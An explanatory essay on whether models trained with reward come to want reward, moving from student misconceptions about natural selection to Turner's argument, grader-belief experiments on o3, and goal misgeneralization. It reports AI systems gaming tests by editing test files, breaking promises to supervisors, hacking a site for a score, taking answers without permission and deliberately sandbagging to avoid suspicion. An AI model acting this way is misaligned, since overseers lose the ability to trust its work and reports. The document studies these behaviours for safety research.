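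The same students endorsed natural selection as the explanation of human origins, with average agreement of 82%, but still got 43% of the inventory wrong. Accepting evolution therefore doesn't guarantee understanding it, and according to Gregory's review, the two are at most weakly related among students.

### How common are the mistakes?

Gregory's table covers about 40 studies from 1975 to 2009, in more than a dozen countries. Gregory concludes that it isn't unusual for fewer than 10% of the people in a study to have a working understanding of natural selection. Even among 182 American students beginning a biology degree, only 3% had an adequate understanding.

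The percentages depend heavily on how much understanding researchers require. Greene tested 322 students of education in North Carolina and credited 3% with a "true" understanding, but 43% with a "functional" one. Of 150 first-year medical students in Australia, 10% had a sound understanding and 41% had at least a partial one. The wording of the question also matters. In a study of 98 Greek ninth-graders, the share who used natural selection ranged from 2% to 40%, depending on how much information the question included.

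Researchers disagree about what these misconceptions are. Some think that students hold a stable but mistaken theory of evolution, which teaching has to replace. Others think that many students have no theory and improvise an explanation from everyday ideas about effort and purpose. The Greek result is relevant because the second view gains some support if the same pupils answer one question well and the next badly. Gregory describes this second view as the less widely accepted.

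More recent studies find that these mistakes persist after years of schooling. Champagne Queloz, Klymkowsky and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic of students' misconceptions using the Biological Concepts Instrument (BCI)*, tested 17- and 18-year-olds in the most academic track of Swiss schools and found that misunderstandings of evolutionary processes and the role of chance were common. The University of Geneva's *Novice Biology Students' Teleological and Essentialist Misconceptions* (2018) reports that such ideas persisted among 93 first-year biology students.

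### Do the mistakes have a common source?

Coley and Tanner (2015), in *Relations between Intuitive Biological Thinking and Biological Misconceptions*, proposed that apparently unrelated errors come from three habits of thought. On this view, teleological thinking, or explaining things by a purpose, leads people to believe that "zebras developed stripes to avoid predators". Essentialist thinking leads them to believe that "different cells have different DNA". Anthropocentric thinking, or reasoning about other living things as if they were like people, leads them to believe that "plants get their food from the soil".

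Coley and Tanner asked 137 undergraduates how far they agreed with six such statements, and why. According to Northeastern University's *Why biology students have misconceptions about science*, 93% of the 69 biology majors and 98% of the 68 other students agreed with at least one. Agreement with each statement could still be much lower. If 40% of students agreed with each one, independently of their other answers, about 95% would agree with at least one.

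Students who agreed with a misconception often used the matching habit of thought to explain their answer, and this link was stronger among the biology majors. Coley and Tanner suggested that university biology might be reinforcing the habits. But they identified the habits from students' written explanations, so some link was almost certain to appear. For example, a student who agrees that zebras developed stripes to avoid predators will probably mention a purpose when explaining why.

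*Relations Between Intuitive Biological Thought and Scientific Misconceptions* (Coley, Betz and colleagues, 2017) avoided this problem by measuring each habit separately. Teleological thinking still predicted agreement with teleological misconceptions, but essentialist thinking didn't predict agreement with any kind of misconception. The patterns were similar for biology majors and other students, which weakens the case that biology courses make things worse. The link between teleological thinking and teleological misconceptions is therefore the best supported part of the proposal.

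Scientific training reduces the habit of explaining nature by purpose but doesn't remove it. *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013) tested how physical scientists, who explicitly reject such explanations, judge them when they have little time to think. Scientists at leading American universities judged explanations true or false, and some of the scientists had to answer under time pressure. Such research uses statements like "the sun makes light so that plants can photosynthesize". The hurried scientists accepted more of the false purpose-based explanations than the unhurried ones did, though still fewer than undergraduates did. They remained accurate on the control items, so they weren't just agreeing with everything. The experiment was about explanations of nature in general, so it doesn't show that the scientists misunderstood natural selection.

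### Is teleology itself the problem?

Many of these errors involve explaining a trait by what it is good for, so some researchers treat teleological explanation itself as the problem to overcome. González Galli and Meinardi (2010) examine the idea that teleological thinking is an obstacle to learning natural selection, in the sense that it is well established and resists change because it explains so much. They add that the way scientists talk about selection can encourage it.

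Kampourakis used to call students' mistakes "teleological", but now thinks this misidentifies the problem. A teleological answer, such as that we have hearts "in order to pump blood", can be a good one. In the case of the beetles, brown colour conceals them in a brown habitat, so they get eaten less and leave more offspring, and the colour becomes more common. Concealment is therefore one of the causes of the colour's presence in later generations, and a biologist can properly say that the beetles are brown in order to be hidden. Kampourakis calls this "selection teleology".

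On this account, the mistake is to think that a trait exists because an outside agent intended it or because the organism needed it. Kampourakis traces both ideas to the design stance, which means treating a feature as if someone had made it for a purpose. A person can take this stance without believing in a designer, by assuming that organisms have the parts they need. That assumption doesn't explain why sharks have gills but dolphins, which also live in the sea, have to come up for air. Selection can account for both, because dolphins descend from land animals that already had lungs. Bird wings are a similar case, since eagles fly with them, penguins swim with them and ostriches do neither.

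The philosopher Robert Cummins has objected that traits don't evolve because of their functions, since competing variants usually have the same function. The legs of slow deer and fast deer are both for running, so if the fast deer leave more offspring, "for running" doesn't explain why their kind of leg spread. Kampourakis replies that philosophers have since combined the study of what a trait does now with the study of how it spread. That reply works well for the beetles, where only one of the two colours conceals. A full explanation of the deer's legs also has to include the fact that one kind did the job better.

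Kampourakis accepts that functions aren't always products of selection, but suggests that teachers treat them that way because students will otherwise attribute them to design. This simplification might encourage a milder error that Kelemen warns of, "naïve adaptationism", in which people assume that every trait evolved for its function, when some are by-products of other traits.

Part of the dispute is about what "teleology" means. Anyone who defines it as attributing intentions to nature will regard it as an error, while Kampourakis uses the word for any explanation of a feature by what it does. Kelemen agrees that "mammals evolved kidneys to filter blood" is sound if the speaker has the right evolutionary history in mind, but thinks students usually don't. So they disagree mainly about how much a teacher should infer from a student's "in order to".

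The evidence is mixed on whether students mean purpose-based wording literally. In a study listed in Gregory's table, Tamir and Zohar interviewed 28 Israeli pupils. In Grade 10, 88% accepted teleological (purpose-based) descriptions and 81% believed that animals wish, try or strive to change. In Grade 12, 75% still accepted the descriptions, but only 42% believed that animals strive to change. For many of the older pupils, the wording seems to have been a convenient way of speaking. However, Jungwirth found that most students took human-like descriptions of adaptation literally, and Moore and colleagues concluded from a study of 126 South African undergraduates that students don't separate the shorthand from the genetics. Kampourakis seems right that "in order to" isn't a mistake in itself, but a teacher who hears it still needs to ask how the trait arose.

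### What a trait is for and what the organism wants

Someone can correctly explain why a trait spread and still be wrong about what the animal that has it wants. Sweet foods were a good source of energy for our ancestors, and those who liked them probably left more offspring. But people eat cake because they like sugar, not because they want to reproduce deep down, and they can like sugar without any interest in having children.

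Tooby and Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued in their 1992 essay *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* that organisms are better thought of as executing adaptations than as maximizing fitness, which is a measure of reproductive success. Selection spread bodily and mental mechanisms that helped organisms reproduce in past environments. An animal inherits those mechanisms, such as hunger, fear of heights or attraction to a mate, but not a general aim of leaving as many descendants as possible against which it checks each action.

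The difference shows when the environment changes. People went on liking sugar after it began to damage their health and their chances of having children. If they ate in order to maximize their reproduction, they would have lost that liking. People also use contraception, which lets them satisfy their desire for sex without reproducing. A reed warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick in its nest is doing what usually helped its ancestors' young to survive, even though the chick may have pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest.

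A trait can also have a function in an organism that has no motives. According to Kampourakis, a trait has a function if natural selection favoured it for a particular effect, so its function depends on its history. An oak's leaves have the function of capturing light, though the oak wants nothing. An animal's wants may match a trait's function, as when a hungry eagle uses its wings to catch a fish, or they may be unrelated to it.

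Some people do want as many descendants as possible, and a few have donated sperm hundreds of times. But natural selection shaped everyone, and few people have this ambition, so selection alone can't explain it. To learn whether someone has it, we would have to look at what that person says and does, especially when having more children conflicts with other things people want.

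## Does a model trained on reward want reward?

Training a model on reward does not by itself show that the model wants reward, because the reward only scales a parameter update. Many people see a model give more correct answers after developers reward it for them, and conclude that it wants the reward.

Whether a model wants reward matters, even if the usual argument that it does is poor. A model that wants to write working code would presumably do so even when nobody checks, but one that wants a high score might cut corners whenever it expected the checker to miss them. People could not predict this from its good record under supervision.

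### Turner's argument

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner published an essay arguing against this inference. Turner had accepted it even while doing a PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning.

One of the essay's examples is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste sets off a reward signal in the brain, and learning strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, such as the thought that the shop is nearby or that it would be fun to see friends. Hardly any of these thoughts are about reward. If the person were instead thinking "this will really activate my reward circuits", learning would strengthen that thought, and the person would gradually come to act more for the sake of reward. On this account, reward strengthens a desire for reward only if something like that desire already influences what the person does.

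Turner applies the same reasoning to a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, which was probably about rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns that the button changes its parameters, it still has no obvious reason to press it, since the main effect would be to make it press the button again. If it cares about clearing rubbish, it may even avoid the button, because a robot in the habit of pressing it would clear less.

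Something has to bring about a thought before training can strengthen it. A critic might object that the robot could think early on that clearing rubbish leads to reward, and training would then strengthen that thought. Turner replies that a robot working in a blue room could equally well think that clearing rubbish leads to seeing a blue wall, yet nobody expects it to end up loving blue walls.

Some theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms will find the policy with the most reward. Turner points out that the theorems' conditions don't hold in the real world, where no agent can try everything. If those conditions held for people, everyone would eventually seek out an extremely rewarding drug, even one on the other side of the world.

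Turner later separated three claims in the essay:

- Reward is not a trained model's goal by definition.
- In realistic settings, reward functions do not represent goals.
- Systems trained by reinforcement learning will not, in fact, mainly pursue the reward signal.

The claim about definitions is correct, since a textbook's definition of an agent's goal doesn't settle what a trained network is doing.

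The claim about reward functions is mostly right too. Only the difference between the reward and its baseline affects the parameters, so the reward can't simply measure how good an outcome is. Developers also reward intermediate steps that they don't value for their own sake, because this speeds up learning. But a reward of 1 for winning at chess and 0 otherwise describes the aim of the game well.

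The claim about what trained systems will pursue is a prediction, and it could be false even if the other two claims are true.

### Planners, and systems that can see their rewards

Turner's essay dealt with policy-gradient algorithms, such as REINFORCE and PPO. The writer gwern objected that other families of algorithms optimize for reward quite directly.

The main example in their dispute was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. It searches through possible future moves, using a network that estimates how good each position is. According to gwern, a long enough search reaches the ends of games, where the reward depends only on whether the program won or lost, so errors in the network's estimates eventually stop affecting the result. Programs of this kind will give up territory in Go when they are ahead, because that makes the win safer and a bigger win brings no extra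 reward. One would expect this from a program that pursues the reward and does not separately value territory.

Turner replied that AlphaZero's search optimizes the network's estimates. Training has tied those estimates to reward, but they may track something else that coincided with reward in the past. Turner accepted that a system optimizes reward if most of its power comes from searching on the reward itself. So the two disagree mainly about how far a real, limited search corrects the estimates that guide it.

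A language model can be part of a system that searches for high reward without itself pursuing reward. For example, a company might sample 20 answers from a model, score them with a reward model and show the user the highest-scoring one. The system searches for high reward, but the model that wrote the answers may not be trying to get a high score.

Other systems receive reward as an input. A decision transformer, for instance, takes a target level of reward and produces actions that fit it. That is still different from wanting reward, since the same network will produce low-reward actions if given a low target.

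Another example from gwern is harder to reconcile with Turner's view. A machine has two levers, and only the left one gives reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever. If someone stops training and then swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling left and gets no reward. A second network has a memory, receives the record of its past rewards, and is trained on a machine whose levers keep swapping. After a swap, it might pull the wrong lever five times and then switch to the one that gives reward, even though its parameters are no longer changing. The same policy-gradient algorithm can train both networks, but only the one with a memory adjusts its actions to get more reward.

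This shows that a policy-gradient algorithm can produce a system that pursues reward, but not that it usually will, because the network learned to use the record of rewards in a setting where that record was the best guide to what to do. Whether modern language models learn something similar depends on their training and has to be tested.

### Cheating and caring about the score

A model can cheat without wanting reward, though people often take cheating as proof that it does. A coding model may hardcode the answers to a test so that a program passes without doing what the user asked. This is called specification gaming, or often reward hacking, and the term describes the model's behavior, whatever its motive. Reward-seeking is one possible motive, in which the model bases its actions on what it thinks the grader will reward. Meinke (2026) gives an example of each combination of specification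 gaming and reward-seeking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*.

| | Behaves as intended | Games the specification |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasons about what will score well** | Sees that it could hardcode the answers, expects a grader to catch this, and solves the task properly | Concludes that hardcoding will score higher, and does it |
| **Doesn't reason about the score** | Just solves the task | A boat in a racing game circles to collect points and never finishes, with no idea what a reward is |

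Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader makes no mistakes. A model that wants to help the user and a model that wants the grader's approval both write working code and earn the same reward, so training can't favour one motive and an observer can't tell which one the model has. Adding new kinds of task to the training doesn't necessarily help, because a model that can work out what each new grader rewards will do well on those tasks too.

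Reading the model's reasoning helps somewhat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a test in which a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 noted the conflict and gave an even number. However, the researchers chose this example by hand. A model may also write "to get a higher reward" as a loose way of saying "to do this well", or because it was trained on many stories about AI systems that talk like that.

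Models can also take the grader into account without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic studied its models' internal activity during training. A monitor of this activity in Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled episodes, even where the model never mentioned grading. When Anthropic pushed Claude Fable 5's internal activity away from its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, which suggests that the representation was helping it earn reward.

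### Giving a model opposite beliefs

The two motives lead to different behaviour if the model believes the grader rewards one thing and its users or developers want another. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what models believed. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour.

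They could have put the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model might not believe it, or might suspect a test and act accordingly. When they tried such prompts, one model identified the grader's stated preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. So they trained the beliefs into the parameters, in four steps:

1. They described a fictional world in which, say, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another.
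2. A language model expanded each side's preference into about 4,600 invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model being tested on these documents, and another copy on a mirror-image set with the preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks, without mentioning the preferences, and compared what they did.

The documents described what each party wanted but never showed an AI system acting on it, because a model might have imitated such examples. Most tests used style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in Python code.

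Giving two parties conflicting preferences solved a problem that had spoiled earlier trials. If a model learns only that the grader likes double quotation marks, it may infer that users like them too, and use them to be helpful. In one earlier trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a preference in European law. The model inferred that the leadership endorsed European law, and followed that preference.

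The measure is a difference between two rates:

gap = R(grader wants f, other party wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, other party wants f)

Here f is a feature of the model's behaviour, such as using double quotation marks, and R is how often the feature appears. If a model uses them 70% of the time when the grader wants them and 30% when the other party does, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of about 0. To compare features, the researchers use the logarithm of the odds instead of the raw rate, because a feature that is already common can't become much more common.

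To check the method, they trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the gaps correctly showed whom each version was trying to please. On three other coding tests, though, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers suspect that its training was too weak, since the original model already favoured the grader. That seems plausible, but it makes the size of any one gap hard to interpret. Comparisons between versions of the same model are more reliable, because a bias in the documents should affect every version similarly.

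### The o3 results

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four copies of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so the public did not use these copies. The researchers fine-tuned 36 versions of each copy, one for each combination of three features of coding style, six pairs of parties and two directions. They then tested every fine-tuned version on 14 sets of coding tasks.

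On average, the later copies sided with the grader more strongly, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gaps changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership. This makes it unlikely that the later copies were just better at absorbing documents or more inclined to obey any authority. The increase was clear on the short Python problems and on a test about promises, but results were mixed on two of the other main tests.

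In the promise test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish its coding task. The researchers used new documents here, in which either the grader wanted the task completed at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

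| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy sometimes wrote out its reasons. In one attempt, it wrote that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, but that the grader would run tests and fail an honest answer, so it would break the promise.

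The late copy broke promises about as often before it had learned anything from the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that they taught it to. Believing that the grader rewards completion barely changed the rate, but when the copy believed that the grader rewards honesty, it mostly kept its word. The early copy broke fewer promises after either set of documents, perhaps because they all brought honesty to mind. In a second test, where the model could falsify figures in a report, the gap was again small early in the run and large late.

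These numbers help to rule out the explanation that the late copy cared only about finishing the task. A commenter on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* suggests a similar goal for o3, saying that it wants to "solve the task" in certain kinds of coding work, and doubts that it would short-circuit its reward if it could. If the late copy had cared only about finishing, it would have broken its promise whatever the grader wanted. The drop to 9% suggests that it also cared what the grader thought, or at least acted as if it did.

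Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks, where it learned to pass by editing the test files. When the models chose between two ways of building a list in Python, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the cheating one. The documents contained nothing about editing tests, so the cheating model seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them. For a cheating version of another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood had also noticed that the Kimi model learned reward-seeking more slowly and reasoned about it less openly.

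The results show that some models' behavior depends on what they believe the grader wants, and that this dependence can grow during reinforcement learning. On these tests, the late copy of o3 seems to have had the grader's approval as a goal. But the definition of reward-seeking covers both models that value approval for its own sake and models that want it as a means to something else, such as keeping developers from changing their goals. These tests can't distinguish between the two, because both would side with the grader.

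The evidence also comes mainly from short programming tasks and a single reinforcement learning run. The fine-tuning may have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend, and they didn't broadly compare each model before and after it. They expect reward-seeking to vary with context, so a model that tries to please graders when coding might not do so in ordinary conversation.

### An attempt with Olmo 3

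*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes a project for an AI safety course that tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 was a good choice because its developers published copies of the model from before and after its reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

That could mean that Olmo's training didn't make it a reward-seeker. Models differ in size and in how much reinforcement learning they get, and even in the original study the effect was much weaker for Kimi K2.5 than for gpt-oss-120b. But the method can also fail without anyone noticing. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could reflect a poor set-up. Models sometimes answer direct questions about the documents correctly but don't recall them during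 a task. A researcher could make a negative result convincing by training a version of the same model to please its grader and showing that the method detects the difference.

Meinke, who supervised the o3 study, wrote in the same month that models now become reward-seeking fairly consistently. Anthropic's findings about its own models give this some support, since they come from a different developer and method. Meinke also cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get a high score. Training had surely never rewarded that action, so Meinke takes it as a sign that the models had learned to seek reward more generally. The Olmo result is a reason not to assume that the claim holds for every model trained this way.

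### Turner's later view and test

By 2025, Turner had withdrawn one of the essay's arguments, which was that a desire for reward would have to form early in reinforcement learning to become a model's main goal, before the model knew about reward. A language model already knows about reward when reinforcement learning begins, like the person who went for pizza with reward in mind. The argument may hold for a robot that learns everything from scratch, and people do come to love their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system.

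Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, partly for this reason. Models may also have learned a stereotype from their training text that clever AI systems always seek reward, and then act it out. And language models are easier to steer than Turner expected, so a developer who wanted a reward-seeker could probably get one by asking for it. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't unintentionally produce a system that mainly pursues the reward signal.

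Turner's evidence for this prediction includes an experiment from 2024, when models were much less capable. Denison and colleagues at Anthropic rewarded a model for gaming a series of tasks, starting with flattery and moving on to more serious cheating. They then gave it a chance to edit the code that calculated its reward, which it did in well under 1% of trials. Turner takes the low rate as a sign that models don't care about tampering with their reward. The result does count against a strong and simple urge to increase reward. However, a model that cares about approval might leave the code alone because it expects to get caught, or because it never thinks of editing it.

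Turner has also said what result would prove the prediction wrong. When a system could either complete the task or get more reward, but not both, it would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time across a variety of tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for example by changing the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. The behaviour must come from standard reinforcement learning, not from telling the model to maximize reward or training it on examples of doing so. Ordinary specification gaming doesn't count.

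The o3 results meet part of this test. The models' sensitivity to the grader grew during normal reinforcement learning, and 87% is above Turner's threshold. But 87% is how often the model broke a promise in order to finish its task, so it wasn't giving up the task for reward. It deceived a supervisor in the scenario and didn't interfere with the process that assigned the reward. In the tests of coding style, it could both solve the problem and please the grader.

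Other behaviour looks more like reward-seeking. When the model gave an even number to a user who had asked for an odd one, it put the grader ahead of the task. In tests designed to bring out such behaviour, the o3 copies aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts, well below 70%. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report about a Claude Mythos model that got hold of a task's correct answers without permission. It then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That comes close to deceiving the grader, but it is one incident.

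None of these results meets the whole test, so Turner's prediction still stands as worded, but it is compatible with a good deal of reward-seeking. A model might care only about its grader's approval and still never tamper with anything, because doing the work well is usually the safer way to get approval. Developers who want to know how a model will behave when nobody is checking would be just as worried about that model.

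Turner also has a stricter version of the prediction, about where the behaviour comes from. To refute it, researchers would also have to show that the model wasn't imitating a stereotype about AI, for instance by getting the same result from a model trained on no text about AI. The o3 study didn't test for this.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If an AI model can score well without thinking about the grader, it isn't obvious why training would make it think about the grader more often. *Physics of RL* (Meinke, 2026) offers a possible answer with a simple mathematical model. In it, the AI either reasons about the grader on each attempt at a task or relies on "local" skills, such as knowing how to sort a list. Both approaches can become perfect with practice, and the one the AI uses more gets more practice.

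When a model trains on only one kind of task, or environment, reasoning about the grader can outcompete local skills in two ways. It may work better from the start, with local skills improving too slowly to catch up. Or the two may start out equally effective, with reasoning about the grader improving faster. Otherwise, local skills, which get most of the practice, catch up, and reasoning about the grader stays rare.

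Training a model on more kinds of task can change the outcome, because a habit may carry over from one kind to another. Getting better at sorting lists does little for summarizing contracts, but asking "what will the grader check?" could help with both. Training on either task would then strengthen that habit, while skills specific to one task have to develop separately.

In a simplified version of the calculation, let p be the share of attempts that involve reasoning about the grader, and let d be the difference in success rate between those attempts and the rest. Expected reward rises by d for each unit of p. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of p, the average policy gradient for that parameter is p(1 − p)d. When p is small, this is roughly p × d, so for the same d, a habit that is ten times rarer is reinforced about a tenth as strongly.

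Suppose training on one kind of task raises p from 1% to 1.01% before the local skills catch up and d falls to 0. If N kinds of task all push on the same parameter, the push is N times as strong. The effect also compounds, because each rise in p makes the next push stronger. While p remains small, 1/p falls by about N, which gives these results.

| Share of attempts at the start | Kinds of task | Share when local skills catch up |
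|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1.01% |
| 1% | 50 | 2% |
| 1% | About 100 | Reasoning about the grader takes over |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | Reasoning about the grader takes over |

In this version, a habit that starts out a tenth as common needs about ten times as many kinds of task to take over. The fuller model in *Physics of RL* has a similar trade-off, and however rare the habit is at first, it takes over if the tasks are varied enough. The boundary between the cases where it takes over and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

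The result assumes that reasoning about the grader gives some advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the local skills do. These assumptions may not hold for real models, and readers of *Physics of RL* raised doubts about both. One pointed out that general skills unrelated to reward, such as arithmetic, also help with many kinds of task, so variety should favour them too. Another thought that motives tied to a particular kind of task might bring the best strategies to mind more readily than thinking about reward would. Meinke also assumes that getting better at the task itself doesn't help a model that reasons about the grader, but admits that this is probably unrealistic. For example, a model that wants the grader to pass its code still has to know how to write code.

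The growth of reward-seeking during the o3 run is consistent with this account, but the researchers only compared earlier and later copies from one run and didn't vary the mix of tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has since introduced a more general framework for measuring why traits spread during training. For reward-seeking in particular, Meinke suggests training a small model on each kind of task separately and then on larger and larger mixtures. If the account is right, reward-seeking should be able to take over from a rarer start as the mixture grows.

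## Does a model take on the goal its trainers intended?

Many people who doubt that a model wants reward still infer its goal from what its developers trained it to do. They reason that a model trained to help people wants to help people.

Suppose a shop trains a model to handle refund requests, and in every training example the customer qualifies for a refund. A model that aims to apply the shop's policy will grant every request, as will one that aims to please customers or one that has simply learned to say yes. All three get perfect scores, and a million more examples of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. They differ only when a customer asks for a refund that the policy rules out, which never happens in training. The managers intended the model to follow the policy, but only the examples and the scores affected its parameters.

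### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, the video game in Ringer's forum post. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train a neural network to play it. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorizing a few of them. But in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

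After training, the agent reached the coin reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, it still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent in a new setting keeps its abilities but appears to pursue something other than what earned it reward. Dying or getting stuck would instead be a failure of capability.

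The coin count alone can hide the failure, because an agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training got the coin in 59% of the test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was heading for the end wall or just moving right by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. PPO also trains a critic, which estimates how much reward each position will lead to. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. So the same training had tied the agent's movement to going right and the critic's estimates to the wall, and the trainers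 had intended neither.

Moving right may be only a habit, like the thermostat's rule, and not a goal. Langosco and colleagues suggest testing this by comparing how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if it were following a rule with no aim. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the target's old location was goal-directed, compared with about 7% for a path that got stuck. The calculation is impractical for a game as complex as CoinRun, so it can't settle whether that agent had a goal. Whether or not it did, knowing that it was trained to get the coin was a poor guide to what it would do.

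### When more training examples help

The original training levels varied a great deal, but the coin's position never changed. When 2% of the levels had the coin in a random place instead, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

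Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in a maze game. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the agent still went to that corner after they moved the cheese. They then trained agents on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere within a region around the corner, using regions of different sizes. The agents kept relying on the location unless the region was quite large.

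In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then had the agent choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether the agent succeeded depends on whether the trainers wanted it to seek lines or yellow things. Nothing in the training distinguished the two goals, so the choice depended on which feature this kind of network learns more readily.

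Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it correlates with the intended one in training and is easier to learn. It may be easier because it depends on simpler features or because the agent gets feedback on it more often. In their game Keys and Chests, an agent collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens with one. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the hard part. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the row of collected keys displayed on the screen.

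### Means treated as ends

In Keys and Chests the reward was correct, and the agent learned to pursue the means to it. People can also confuse means with ends in the reward itself. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Alice may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If the assistant wrongly assumes she likes them, it will keep cooking vegetables when it should be looking for a healthier ice cream.

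One might expect this mistake to be harmless, since an agent that gets some reward for useful steps should still take them. Marklund and colleagues show that it can be disastrous, with an example that has three states:

- **Waiting** has a true reward of 0. When the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with only a small probability, ε, and then arrives halfway.
- **Halfway** has a true reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
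- **The goal** has a large true reward, M. The agent then goes back to waiting.

Suppose M is 100 and ε is 1/100. A full round takes 102 steps on average, with 100 spent waiting, one halfway and one at the goal. The true reward per step is therefore (100 − 1) / 102, or about 0.97. Suppose the designers then give the halfway state a reward of 5, a twentieth of the reward for the goal, because it leads to the goal.

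| What the agent does | True reward per step | Designers' reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps making full rounds | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stops halfway for good | −1 | 5 |
| Never leaves the waiting state | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes the designers' reward will stop halfway and stay there permanently, which is the worst it could do by the true measure. This happens because the agent can reach the goal only rarely but can stay in the halfway state indefinitely. Even a reward of 1 for the halfway state would be enough to cause this, since staying there would earn 1 per step, while a full round would average only 101/102 per step.

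Designers can make this mistake without deciding to reward a halfway step. People choosing between examples to train a reward model tend to prefer one that ends in a promising position, but the standard method assumes they judge only what has happened so far. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data on single steps, the method scores each state on everything it is likely to lead to. With the numbers above and waiting set at 0, the goal scores about 99 and the halfway state about 97.

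Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must use a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that learns to reward patients for briefly resisting a compulsion. It might keep them on short exercises forever, because a cured patient leaves and brings no more reward. How often this happens in practice is an open question, since the therapist is hypothetical and the theorem about small errors covers only the three-state example.

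These cases show that "they trained it to do X" is ambiguous. X may be what the developers wanted or what they rewarded, and the agent on the ladder did well only at what was rewarded. For language models, X may also be what the developers wrote down, since they often write rules for how a model should behave. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) treats the written rules, the developers' intentions and success at getting reward as three separate candidates for a future AI's goal. If the rules require honesty but the graders can only tell whether an answer looks honest, training may favour answers that merely look honest.

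### "It only wants to predict the next word"

People make the same inference from pretraining when they say that a language model only wants to predict the next word. Developers trained the model to predict words, but they also trained it to give helpful answers and perhaps to pass coding tests, so by the same reasoning it would have those goals too. People who make the claim have to explain why only the first stage of training counts.

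The blog essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* says that treating next-token prediction as the model's own goal confuses two levels. Next-token prediction is the objective of the pretraining algorithm, and the resulting network may compute something different. For example, a model that can add will predict the word after "three plus three is" better than one that only knows which words tend to occur together, so gradient descent can produce a network that adds. That network doesn't need to think about predicting words, or want to predict them, when it does a sum.

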